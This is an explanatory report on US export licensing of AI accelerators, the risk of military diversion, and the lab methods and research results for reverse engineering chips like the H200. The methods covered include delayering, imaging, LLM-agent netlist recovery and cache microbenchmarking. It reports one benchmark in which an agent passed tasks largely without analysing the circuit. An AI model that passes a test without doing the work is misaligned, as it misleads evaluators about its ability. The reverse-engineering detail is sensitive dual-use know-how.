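# Reverse engineering and military diversion of exported AI accelerators

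## What is exported with an AI chip, and what the rules restrict

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic AI models use, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies use thousands of accelerators to train models and run them for customers. Armed forces can use the same chips to train and run their own models, and for older military work such as simulating weapons. The United States, whose companies design the leading accelerators, therefore requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced ones to China and some other countries.

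The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants those licences. It has approved the sale of about 880,000 accelerators from below the top tier, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese buyers, according to congressional committee records cited in The Korea Times article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. BIS approved the sales on the assumption that neither the chips nor their benefits will reach a military user or a weapons programme. That assumption fails if a buyer passes the chips, or access to them, to either one, which export officials call diversion. It also fails if a buyer reverse engineers a chip, by taking it apart and working out how the makers designed and built it, and passes on the findings.

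### What arrives in the crate

Data centres rarely buy bare chips. An H200 normally comes as a module, mounted with seven others in a server, and each module contains parts from several companies.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H200's die measures about eight square centimetres and holds roughly 80 billion transistors under many layers of metal wiring. Nvidia designs it and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die. Each stack is made of memory chips joined by vertical wires that run through the silicon. Together, the stacks hold 141 gigabytes and can send the die 4.8 terabytes a second. Specialist memory makers supply them. Since December 2024 the US has controlled such memory as a separate item, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent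 Rules*.

The interposer, a thin slab of finely wired silicon, connects the die and memory, and a larger base beneath it carries the connections out to the board. Together these parts form the package. Packaging is a separate manufacturing skill, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers packaging companies as well as chip foundries. The board adds power regulation and the links through which accelerators exchange data.

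Buyers of AI chips also receive software. Firmware, the small programs stored on the module, starts the chip, manages its power and checks that code loaded later carries the maker's signature. Buyers usually download the drivers, compilers and mathematical libraries (Nvidia's are called CUDA). Most of this software is object code, the form that machines execute, and comes without the source code that programmers wrote.

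Much of the knowledge behind an AI chip stays with its makers. Nvidia keeps the netlist (the list of the circuit's logic gates and their connections), the design files, and the records of what its engineers tried and abandoned. TSMC keeps the process recipes and the experience of getting working chips out of them. A buyer receives the finished chip and has to infer the rest. US export law makes a similar distinction for software. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules, giving a foreign person source code inside the United States counts as an export, but giving the same person object code there does not.

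### Three losses

People who worry about chip exports may fear any of three losses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A military user needs only access to a chip to use its computing power. A weapons institute could rent time from an approved buyer and log in over a network. Every chip would stay in its licensed rack, so an inspector who counted them would find none missing. The loss depends on how many chips the institute uses and for how long, and it stops growing when somebody cuts off the account, though the institute keeps whatever it computed. Export law was slow to address this because it developed around shipments. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that a company selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity,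 software, or technology to the user". BIS reversed this position in November 2026 by requiring a licence for large-scale remote access through data centres anywhere in the world.

The chip itself can be passed on to someone else. This is harder to do secretly, because someone has to pack the hardware, describe it falsely to customs and explain why it is missing from the rack. But the recipient then has computing power that no supplier can switch off by closing an account. Quantity still matters, since a dozen smuggled accelerators are too few to train a leading model.

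Studying an exported chip can reveal design and manufacturing know-how, and that knowledge cannot be taken back. The work requires only a handful of samples, some of which will be destroyed, and the skill to analyse them and use the results. Ten chips out of 880,000 would be one in 88,000, and a data centre could write them off as failures. An approved buyer could do the work in its own laboratory without smuggling anything.

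Refusing to license the export of 10,000 accelerators keeps a large amount of computing power from the buyer, or at least makes it more expensive to get. It does little to keep samples from a determined laboratory, because the same model is on sale elsewhere. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS considers case by case only chips that are already commercially available in the United States. For know-how, then, what an analyst can do with a sample usually matters much more than whether the analyst can get one.

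### How export licensing works

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Under Part 734, they cover everything inside the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. They also cover some goods made entirely abroad, if the goods are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on it. This coverage of foreign-made goods matters for accelerators because TSMC makes most of the dies in Taiwan.

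Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. A controlled item is one that BIS describes in its Commerce Control List, where advanced accelerators fall under entry 3A090. The end user is the person or organisation that ends up with the item, and the end use is what they use it for. Some end users and end uses, including military ones in certain countries, trigger their own licence requirement.

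Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses a shipment of H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai for work on behalf of commercial customers. If the company sells some of them to a firm in Russia, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it hands them to an institute in Beijing, that is an in-country transfer, because the end user has changed. If it keeps the chips but uses them to design missiles, that is also an in-country transfer, because the end use has changed. Some exporters objected when BIS included changes of end use in the definition. BIS replied in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that a licence approves only the end use described in the application.

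The standard first condition of a licence, which BIS described in the same document, forbids re-export or in-country transfer unless a licence, an exception or another authorisation permits it, or the new destination, user and use would not need a licence. BIS can add other conditions, and those it set for H200-class chips in January 2026 include certifications about military users and remote access.

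BIS also restricts exports to parties it names on lists, mainly the Entity List and the Military End-User List. *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye, summarises both. Anyone supplying a party on the Entity List needs a licence. BIS adds parties to that list when it suspects them of acting illegally or against US national security. The Military End-User List works the same way for organisations whose activities support military uses. Companies have got round both lists by trading through affiliates with different names. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties, but it has suspended the rule.

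Finally, the review policy sets how officials approach an application. They either start from refusal, called a presumption of denial, or weigh the particular buyer and use, called case-by-case review. Most of the argument since 2025 over selling H200s to China has been about which policy should apply.

### Total processing performance

BIS decides which accelerators count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. TPP excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip.

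Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without that shortcut:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast as at 16 bits, performing 1,979 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, the same as the 16-bit product apart from rounding. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking more powerful just because it works on shorter numbers. If the products differ, BIS uses the highest.

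A TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled category, and the H200 has more than three times that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, and sets a second limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second on the traffic between the chip and its memory. The H200 is well under both limits. The MI325X is only just under the first, since AMD rates it at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900. Officials very likely chose 21,000 with that chip in mind, and they name it in the rule as an example.

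The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a server with eight H200s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,600. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or 758 H200s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

TPP is a reasonable measure of how much computing power a buyer gets, although it is a peak rate and real programs run slower, but it is a poor measure of how much an engineer could learn from the chip. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and are made with the same family of TSMC processes, so an engineer with a microscope would probably find much the same circuits in either. A limit on TPP therefore restricts military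 computing but does very little to prevent reverse engineering.

### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The Korea Times dates the first limits on Nvidia's best chips to August 2022, when the government restricted particular products. General rules followed in October.

- 7 October 2022: BIS publishes controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- 25 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaces the original chip thresholds, which Nvidia had met by slowing the links between chips.
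- 2 December 2024: high-bandwidth memory comes under control through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and the due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers.
- April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence, and begins to grant licences in August.
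- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* recounts.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the rule on affiliates of listed companies, then suspends it in November; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
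- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the US will allow H200 and MI325X sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases its rule on remote access and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes.

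### Is knowledge recovered from a chip controlled?

The regulations treat "technology" separately from goods. *Technology Definitions*, published by DTSA, the Pentagon agency that reviews technology transfers, gives the legal definition as information necessary for the development, production, use, maintenance or repair of an item. *Export Controlled Technology*, staff guidance from the US national laboratory SLAC, explains that development covers every stage before serial production, such as design, while production covers manufacture, assembly and testing. The information can be a blueprint, a conversation or something a person learns by looking. A licence to ship H200s to China therefore does not cover sending the H200's design files there.

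How the rules apply is much less clear when engineers in China buy the chip lawfully and recover part of the design themselves. The relevant definitions in Part 734 (export, re-export, release, published) do not mention reverse engineering, and their general wording supports an argument on each side.

The argument that the rules cover reverse engineering starts from the definition of "release". Technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology subject to the regulations. Part 734 adds that anyone who causes a release to himself or to another person, "through use of 'access information' or otherwise", needs whatever authorisation an export to that person would need. Sending controlled accelerator designs to an engineer in China requires a licence, and on this reading so does extracting them from the silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security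 noted in 2016 that briefly seeing equipment does not necessarily teach the viewer how to develop or produce it, but stripping a die layer by layer and reconstructing the circuit is a much closer inspection.

However, the definition only works if the recovered information was already subject to US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe controlled technology as generally being in the United States or of US origin, in whole or in part. A netlist that Chinese engineers compiled in China from their own photographs could be considered Nvidia's design in another form, or a new foreign document about a product its owner was free to examine. The rules do cover foreign technology "drawn from" controlled US technology, generally once the US part exceeds 25 per cent of the value (10 per cent for a few embargoed countries), but it is unclear how an official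 would value a recovered circuit. The history of the self-release clause also weakens the case for control, because BIS explained it in 2016 with examples of stolen passwords and hacked databases, where the technology clearly existed as a file before the intruder took it.

Technology is no longer subject to the export regulations once it is available to the public without restriction, and this includes material that anyone may buy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its current definition of "published" in 2015, one commenter called posting on the internet a loophole. BIS confirmed that published technology is not subject to the rules, and left posting by someone other than the rightful owner to other laws. A laboratory that sells its analysis of a chip to anyone may therefore be in a better position under export law than one that sends the same analysis privately to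 an arms maker.

The status of the knowledge is therefore unsettled, but US officials have a stronger case over the chip itself. If BIS approved an accelerator for a commercial data centre, sending it to be dissected looks like a change of end use, and probably of end user, which the standard licence condition forbids without authorisation. What the buyer did with the hardware would be the violation, however a court treated the netlist. That case still relies on inference, because the January 2026 certifications explicitly rule out military users but contain nothing comparable about taking a chip apart.

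Laws that protect chip layouts are more permissive about reverse engineering. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives a layout's owner ten years of protection against copying, but it lets others reproduce the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it, and use what they learn in an original layout. China's layout regulations of 2001 also give ten years of protection, with similar exceptions. A Chinese laboratory could photograph every layer of an H200 for study without infringing the layout right in either country, but a factory that reproduced the layout for sale would infringe it. These exceptions limit only the owner's rights. Under Part 734, complying with a foreign law does not relieve anyone of the duty to comply with US export rules.

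## Laboratory experiments in recovering a chip's circuits

Recovering a chip's circuits usually destroys the chip. Technicians strip the die one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and software turns the photographs into a netlist. Analysts then work out what the gates do. Many researchers who publish on this want to detect tampering or counterfeits, but a buyer who wanted to learn how an H200 works would use the same methods.

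*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering. Eighty-seven cover extracting a netlist from a manufactured chip, and 77 cover analyzing one. The other 23 concern chips that users can rewire with a configuration file, which matter less here.

### From silicon to netlist

The literature usually divides the physical work into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching, image recognition and netlist extraction.

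To prepare a sample, the laboratory first removes the package. Acid dissolves the plastic around most chips, but a metal lid over several dies has to be milled off. Technicians then often cut down through all the layers of one die, which destroys it. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, treat this cross-section as a result in itself, because an electron microscope can measure the materials and dimensions it exposes, which identify the process node. A laboratory that wanted to learn only the shape of TSMC's transistors could stop at this step.

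Technicians also use the cross-section to plan how to take the other samples apart. They remove each layer with liquid chemicals, polishing, plasma or a beam of ions, and have to keep the surface flat. That is difficult on an H200, whose die is nearly three centimetres across and whose lowest wiring layers are only tens of nanometres thick. If the polishing goes slightly too deep at one edge, it removes wires that nobody has photographed. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) warns that a single scratch from dust can ruin a sample.

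A scanning electron microscope then images the exposed layer by moving a beam over it and recording the electrons that come back. Operators use one kind of detector to distinguish metal from the surrounding insulation, and another to show the fine surface relief of transistor gates. The right settings vary between layers of the same chip. The microscope captures only a small area at a time, so operators take many overlapping images.

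Software then stitches the tiles into one picture of each layer and stacks the layers in alignment. It lines up neighbouring tiles by the features they share and adjusts the whole mosaic so that small errors do not accumulate. An error as wide as the gap between two wires can connect the wrong wires, which is why *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) stresses precise alignment.

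Image recognition software labels the wires, transistor gates and vias (vertical connections between layers) in the pictures. Most digital logic is built from a few hundred or a few thousand standard cells, which are small ready-made gate designs that recur all over the die. Once an analyst has worked out what a cell does, software can search for every other copy. Some designers make this harder by camouflaging cells so that different gates look alike. Researchers increasingly use machine learning for this work, but the models need a lot of labelled images, and a model trained on one chip often does badly on another because the materials, shapes and contrast differ.

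Finally, software traces each wire and via from cell to cell and writes out the netlist. At this point the netlist is "flat", meaning that it is one undivided list for the whole circuit.

Errors in one step carry through to later ones. If a speck of dust hides a via, the recognition software misses it, the extraction software leaves a wire unconnected, and an analyst may later fail to recognise an adder because one of its gates seems to have no input. Residue between two wires can make the software record a short circuit that was never on the chip. Most recognition methods assume clean images, which Karadağ and colleagues consider impossible to get in practice. They expect people to keep correcting the output by hand, and say that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip.

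The H200's die has 80 billion transistors, so even a very low error rate would leave a lot of correction work. One mistake per million transistors, for example, would mean 80,000 mistakes. A person who found and fixed one every minute would need about 1,300 hours. Finding the mistakes would probably be harder than fixing them, since a wrong connection often looks as plausible as the right one.

Extra samples help. An approved buyer with thousands of accelerators can compare the same region on several dies and discard anything that appears on only one.

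### Making sense of the gates

Researchers call a flat netlist a "sea of gates". It has no meaningful names and no marked boundaries between modules. A reader can see that one gate feeds another but not why.

Analysts begin by grouping gates. A 32-bit number is stored in 32 flip-flops, which are one-bit memories, and the same signal normally controls when they all take a new value. Flip-flops that share a control signal therefore probably belong together. The logic around each bit also tends to look alike, because the chip does the same thing to every bit of a number. Analysts can find larger modules by looking for gates with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the chip, or for gates that are close together on the die.

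The analyst next works out what each group does. This can be done by comparing the group with a library of known circuits, or by looking for characteristic structures, such as the chain of carry signals that links the bits of an adder. Once the analyst suspects that a group is a particular multiplier, a solver can check the guess against every possible input. Control circuits step through a set of states, each of which depends on the one before, so to find them analysts look for flip-flops whose outputs loop back to their own inputs.

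Most published work stops at about the point where the blocks have been identified. Few researchers have tried to work out the algorithm from those blocks, which requires analysing the control circuits together with the arithmetic they direct. Karadağ and colleagues cite one project that produced a Python program with the same behaviour as the recovered circuit, partly by tracing simulations by hand. The only method they found for the last step, explaining why the designers built the circuit that way, was manual work by experts.

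Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of reverse engineering a chip, mainly because of the human effort involved. Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse engineering always succeeds with sufficient resources, so what matters is how much time and money it takes. In 2019, they had no good way to measure the part that depends on the analyst's skill.

An AI accelerator is probably easier to understand than one would expect from its transistor count, because its main computing block is repeated many times. The H200's die contains 144 copies of this block, 132 of them switched on. An analyst who understood one copy would understand most of the chip's arithmetic, though not the memory system and links that supply the copies with data.

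### How far open research has got

Only 40 of the survey's papers on physical chips gave a usable process node. Most of them dealt with chips made at nodes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which factories introduced from 1999 to 2010. Four dealt with FinFETs, transistors introduced around 2012 whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin. None dealt with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel.

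The H200 and MI325X both use FinFETs, so the lack of work on gate-all-around transistors matters less for them. It matters more that the few FinFET papers fall in a category that starts at 22 nanometres, while TSMC makes the H200 on a much denser process.

Karadağ and colleagues also tried to repeat published results. They found 30 artefacts (software, image collections and other material that researchers had released with their papers) and could reproduce key results from only seven. The other results may still be correct, since five artefacts were no longer accessible and others lacked the images, netlists or scoring tools needed to repeat the experiment. But a new laboratory could not download a working method and apply it to an H200. It would have to build much of the software itself or hire people who already had.

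How much does this say about a determined government? Very little, I would argue, if the evidence is only a count of papers.

The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, so practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work, where people publish less. Artefacts were released for 10 per cent of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7 per cent of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. The lack of open papers on chips like the H200 is therefore weak evidence that no state or company has successfully reverse-engineered one.

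### How long a whole die takes

A rough calculation shows what imaging an H200-sized die would involve. The microscope settings below are illustrative. A die of 814 square millimetres, with pixels 5 nanometres wide, gives:

814 × 10¹² nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 33 trillion pixels per layer

If the microscope spends 100 nanoseconds on each pixel, one layer takes about 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days. The table assumes 15 layers, imaged at the same settings unless otherwise stated.

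| Set-up | One layer | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One microscope, whole die | 38 days | 19 months |
| Ten microscopes, whole die | 3.8 days | 8 weeks |
| One microscope, one block of 3 mm² | 3.3 hours | 50 hours |
| One microscope, whole die, 2.5 nm pixels | 5 months | 6 years |

A laboratory can run ten microscopes in parallel by giving each a different layer from a different die. Imaging one block instead of the whole die saves far more time. A coarse picture of the die shows where the repeated computing blocks are, and technicians then need a flat surface over only a few square millimetres, an advantage Fyrbiak and colleagues also point out.

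The real times could be longer or shorter. The narrowest wires on a chip of this generation are roughly 15 nanometres wide, or three pixels at the first setting, and a noisy image might force the operator to use smaller pixels or spend longer on each one. Moving the stage, refocusing and overlapping the tiles also add time. But the upper layers have much thicker wires, and imaging one of these layers with 20-nanometre pixels takes about two and a half days instead of 38.

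Storage is manageable too. At one byte per pixel, images of 15 layers take up about 490 terabytes, which is not much for a company that runs data centres. The microscope time needed would stop a university group with one instrument, but probably not a well-funded laboratory. Clean delayering and accurate recognition seem to be the more serious obstacles.

### Imaging chips with X-rays

X-rays pass through material that stops electrons, so they can image a chip's layers without stripping them. Ordinary X-ray lenses cannot focus finely enough to show modern wiring, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and record how the X-rays scatter at each position. An algorithm then finds the image that fits all the scattering patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

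In 2017 a team at a Swiss research centre imaged pieces of two chips, one of them an Intel processor. The team's paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, gives a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. Each piece was about 10 micrometres across, and wires 45 nanometres wide were clearly visible, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*. The imaging did not damage the sample, but preparing the sample destroyed the chip, because the team had to cut a tiny pillar out of it, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*.

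The same group later adapted the method to flat samples, which removed the need for a pillar. In two days, it imaged a region 40 micrometres wide on a 16-nanometre FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

The group reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024, on a piece of a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that the X-ray beam was wobbling, so the researchers replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by the beam's position and added up the ones that matched. The piece was under 5 micrometres across, and collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to an hour.

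At the H200's average density, a pillar 5 micrometres across contains about 2,000 transistors. The whole die would make about 41 million pillars, and even at an hour each, one instrument would need about 4,700 years to image them. X-ray imaging at this resolution is useful for checking a doubtful spot in the electron-microscope images or measuring how a factory built its transistors, but it is far too slow to replace delayering for a whole accelerator.

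Later work has done more to widen access to X-ray imaging than to increase the area imaged. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *Invited*, list imaging of fully intact dies among the advantages of X-rays, though their own 4-nanometre resolution came from a small sample. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections*, achieved a resolution below 8 nanometres at China's new High Energy Photon Source. They imaged a standard test pattern, so the result does not show how well the instrument would perform on a chip. It does suggest that a Chinese laboratory would not need to go abroad for this kind of imaging.

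Most laboratories have no synchrotron, the large ring-shaped machine that supplies intense X-ray beams. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues built a tabletop alternative around an electron microscope at the US standards institute NIST, described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, far too coarse to show the fine wiring of an H200.

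### Language models and netlists

Netlist analysis has changed faster than imaging. Karadağ and colleagues, whose literature search ended in December 2025, described full automation as still elusive. By November 2026, several teams were using language models to do large parts of the analysis on small circuits.

In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) tried to turn anonymous gates back into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the readable form in which engineers write a chip's logic. Their system, LOCA, groups related flip-flops with all the gates that determine their next values, and a separate language-model agent rewrites each group as compact code. A conventional checking program then either proves that the code matches the gates or returns an input for which they differ, in which case the agent can try again. If the agent keeps failing, LOCA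 leaves the original gates in place. Other agents assemble the pieces, with a proof at every step.

A proof alone is not enough, since a gate-by-gate copy would pass it. Efe and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the basic logical operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) have disappeared:

R = 1 − (operators in the answer ÷ operators in the netlist)

If a netlist has 1,000 operators and the answer has 300, R is 70 per cent. The paper counts a recovery as successful when the proof holds and R exceeds 60 per cent.

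LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, while giving a model the whole netlist succeeded on six. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 individual attempts, compared with 7 of 152 for the whole-netlist method. With a cheap model, its median cost was under a dollar. The largest circuit recovered was a 20,794-gate part of Intel's 80386, a processor from 1985, which an early version of LOCA recovered in one of two attempts for about $25. An H200 has billions of gates, but comparing that circuit with the whole die is somewhat too pessimistic, because LOCA works on small groups of gates and accelerators repeat their blocks. The final proof of equivalence is the step that gets harder as the circuit grows.

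In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to direct specialised tools and recovered equivalent high-level code for all 30 arithmetic circuits from a 2022 design contest.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences started one step earlier in *HWRE-Bench*, with layout files that record the exact shapes on each layer. They asked agents to find eight planted defects in a circuit of about 2,000 cells. One agent passed in two of four valid runs from the layout and three of five from the netlist, too few runs to show a difference in success. When working from the layout, the agent wrote its own program to extract the netlist without being asked. In a separate case, an agent took under ten minutes to recover a working model of a 7-nanometre accelerator for softmax, a function that language models use constantly.

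These impressive results all start after the hardest physical work is done. A layout file has none of the dust, blur or missing wires found in images of a real chip. LOCA assumes the netlist is correct, and its proofs show only that the new code matches that netlist. If someone misread a via when extracting the netlist, the new code would reproduce the error and still pass the proof.

Agents may also help to repair such mistakes. In the softmax case, the agent noticed that some wires had no source, realised that its extraction had missed a metal layer, and fixed the error. Karadağ and colleagues had suggested that some errors might take less work to correct in the netlist than in the images, and this case shows what that could look like. It is only one example, though, and a missing layer is easier to spot than a few thousand scattered errors.

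An agent can pass a test without understanding the circuit. When Zhou and colleagues reworded one task, the share of the agent's actions spent analysing the netlist fell from 33 to 2 per cent, with no clear change in its success rate. The agent mostly wrote its own model from the specification and compared that model with the circuit. Someone taking apart an H200 would not have a specification to work from.

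### From a netlist to a product

With a perfect netlist of the H200's die, a laboratory could clone the chip's logic, but it would need a good deal more to make the chip. Efe and colleagues' statement that a netlist already allows cloning is therefore true only of the logic.

A factory works from a layout drawn for its own process, and TSMC's cells are designed for TSMC's machines. A copier using another factory would have to arrange and wire the gates again, then check that signals still arrive on time at nearly two billion cycles a second. Some parts would have to be designed separately, such as the circuits that send data off the chip at high speed, because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of their transistors, which a netlist of logic gates doesn't include. The netlist also covers only the die, so the copier would still need high-bandwidth memory and a way to package it beside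 the processor.

Microscopes can measure a finished transistor at the atomic scale. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* describes prototype transistors with channels 5 nanometres thick, in which only about 60 per cent of the silicon atoms sat as they would in a larger crystal. An engineer could use such measurements as a target, but they do not include the process recipe, which specifies the temperatures, gases, timings and order of what may be several hundred steps.

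Even a factory with a working recipe has to learn how to get enough good chips out of it. A simple model puts the yield, the share of dies without a defect, at

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per square centimetre. For a die of 8.14 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 44 per cent, and 0.5 gives less than 2 per cent. Spare computing blocks improve on this, because Nvidia can sell a die with some of its 144 blocks switched off. Bringing D down takes months of production and patient tracing of failures, and earlier copiers of foreign chips had to do that work for themselves.

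A copier would also lack Nvidia's verification suites, the large collections of tests that engineers use to find mistakes before manufacture. These tests are less important for an exact copy, since software can prove that a new layout still matches the recovered netlist. A copier who wanted to change the design would need them much more, because it is hard to know what a change has broken without them, and the netlist does not show which features are deliberate choices and which are workarounds for old bugs.

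Software is another large gap. An exact copy might run Nvidia's compiled programs if the copier also dealt with the signed firmware and any keys written into each chip after manufacture. A modified design would need new drivers and compilers. Zhou and colleagues asked an agent to write a driver for a small undocumented circuit from its layout, a far smaller task than writing an accelerator's software. Of 13 attempts, 11 ended in technical failures or safety refusals, and one of the remaining two passed.

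Finally, the copier needs a factory that can make the design. TSMC makes the H200's die with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch government has not allowed their maker, ASML, to sell to China. Even with a perfect netlist, a Chinese company would have to adapt the design to older equipment, losing some speed, power efficiency or yield. It could more quickly use individual ideas, such as how Nvidia arranges its multipliers or moves data between memory and the computing blocks, in an accelerator that its own factories can already make.

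## What can be learned by running and measuring a chip

Without opening a chip, an engineer can learn much about how Nvidia moves data around the die. The usual method, microbenchmarking, is to write a very small program that exercises one part of the processor and count the clock cycles it takes. Data that arrive after 33 cycles must have come from somewhere much closer than data that take 650. By changing the program a little at a time, researchers work out how big each memory is, how the chip divides it, and which data the chip discards when that memory is full.

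### Finding a cache by timing it

A cache is a small, fast memory on the die that keeps copies of recently used data. The H200 has 132 copies of a computing block called a core. Each core has its own first-level cache, and all the cores share a larger second-level cache.

To measure a chip's caches, a programmer fills an array with numbers, each giving the position of the next number to read. The processor cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, so it cannot hide the delay by working ahead. The program goes through the array once to load the caches. It then goes through again, checks the chip's clock counter before and after, and divides the elapsed cycles by the number of reads. The programmer repeats the test with larger arrays.

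As long as the array fits in a cache, every read is fast. Once it doesn't fit, new data push out old data before the program reads the old data again, and the average delay jumps. The array size at the jump is the capacity of the cache.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and reported the results in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*.

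| Size of the array | Average delay per read | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| Fits in the first-level cache | 33 cycles | First-level cache |
| Up to about 25 MB | 265 cycles | Nearer half of the second-level cache |
| About 25 to 50 MB | Up to 502 cycles | Both halves of the second-level cache |
| Well over 50 MB | 656 cycles | Mostly main memory |

Nvidia gives the second-level cache's capacity as 50 MB, so the jump in access time at that size was expected. The jump at 25 MB shows that the cache has two halves and that a core reaches one of them faster than the other. An RTX 4090, whose cache is undivided, had no such jump at half its cache's capacity.

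Luo and colleagues then timed each read separately instead of averaging. The delays fell into four groups: 258 cycles for the near half, 414 for the far half, and 556 or 744 for main memory, depending on which half the request went through. The average of the last two is 650, close to the 656 cycles from the simpler test.

*Dissecting GPU Memory Hierarchy through Microbenchmarking* (2015) described this read-by-read method, and little of it still requires special skill. *MT4G* (2025) describes a tool that automatically runs the growing-array test on Nvidia and AMD chips.

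### What researchers have recovered

The H20, H100, H200 and H800 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Hopper's caches, based mainly on the H20.

The team first looked for addresses that compete for the same place in the first-level cache. The original data still came back in 31 cycles after the program had read three competing addresses, but reading a fourth removed the data from the cache, so each place holds four items. The team repeated this test across the cache and recovered the formula that assigns addresses to places. The formula was correct for all 15,873 addresses they checked.

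The second-level cache consists of many slices that work in parallel. If two simultaneous updates go to the same slice, they have to take turns and run more slowly. Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of 1,024 addresses and counted 12,288 slow ones. If the chip spread addresses evenly, the number of slices would be:

1,024² ÷ 12,288 = 85.3

A chip can't have a third of a slice. The team therefore proposed that the chip gives each address one of 128 numbers but has only 96 real slices, 32 of which answer to two numbers. The chance that two addresses meet in the same slice is then:

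64 × (1/128)² + 32 × (2/128)² = 3/256 = 1/85.3

This matches the measurement exactly. The H100 had the same organisation but different quantities, such as 80 slices instead of 96. Someone who measures an H20 therefore learns most of the memory design of the whole generation.

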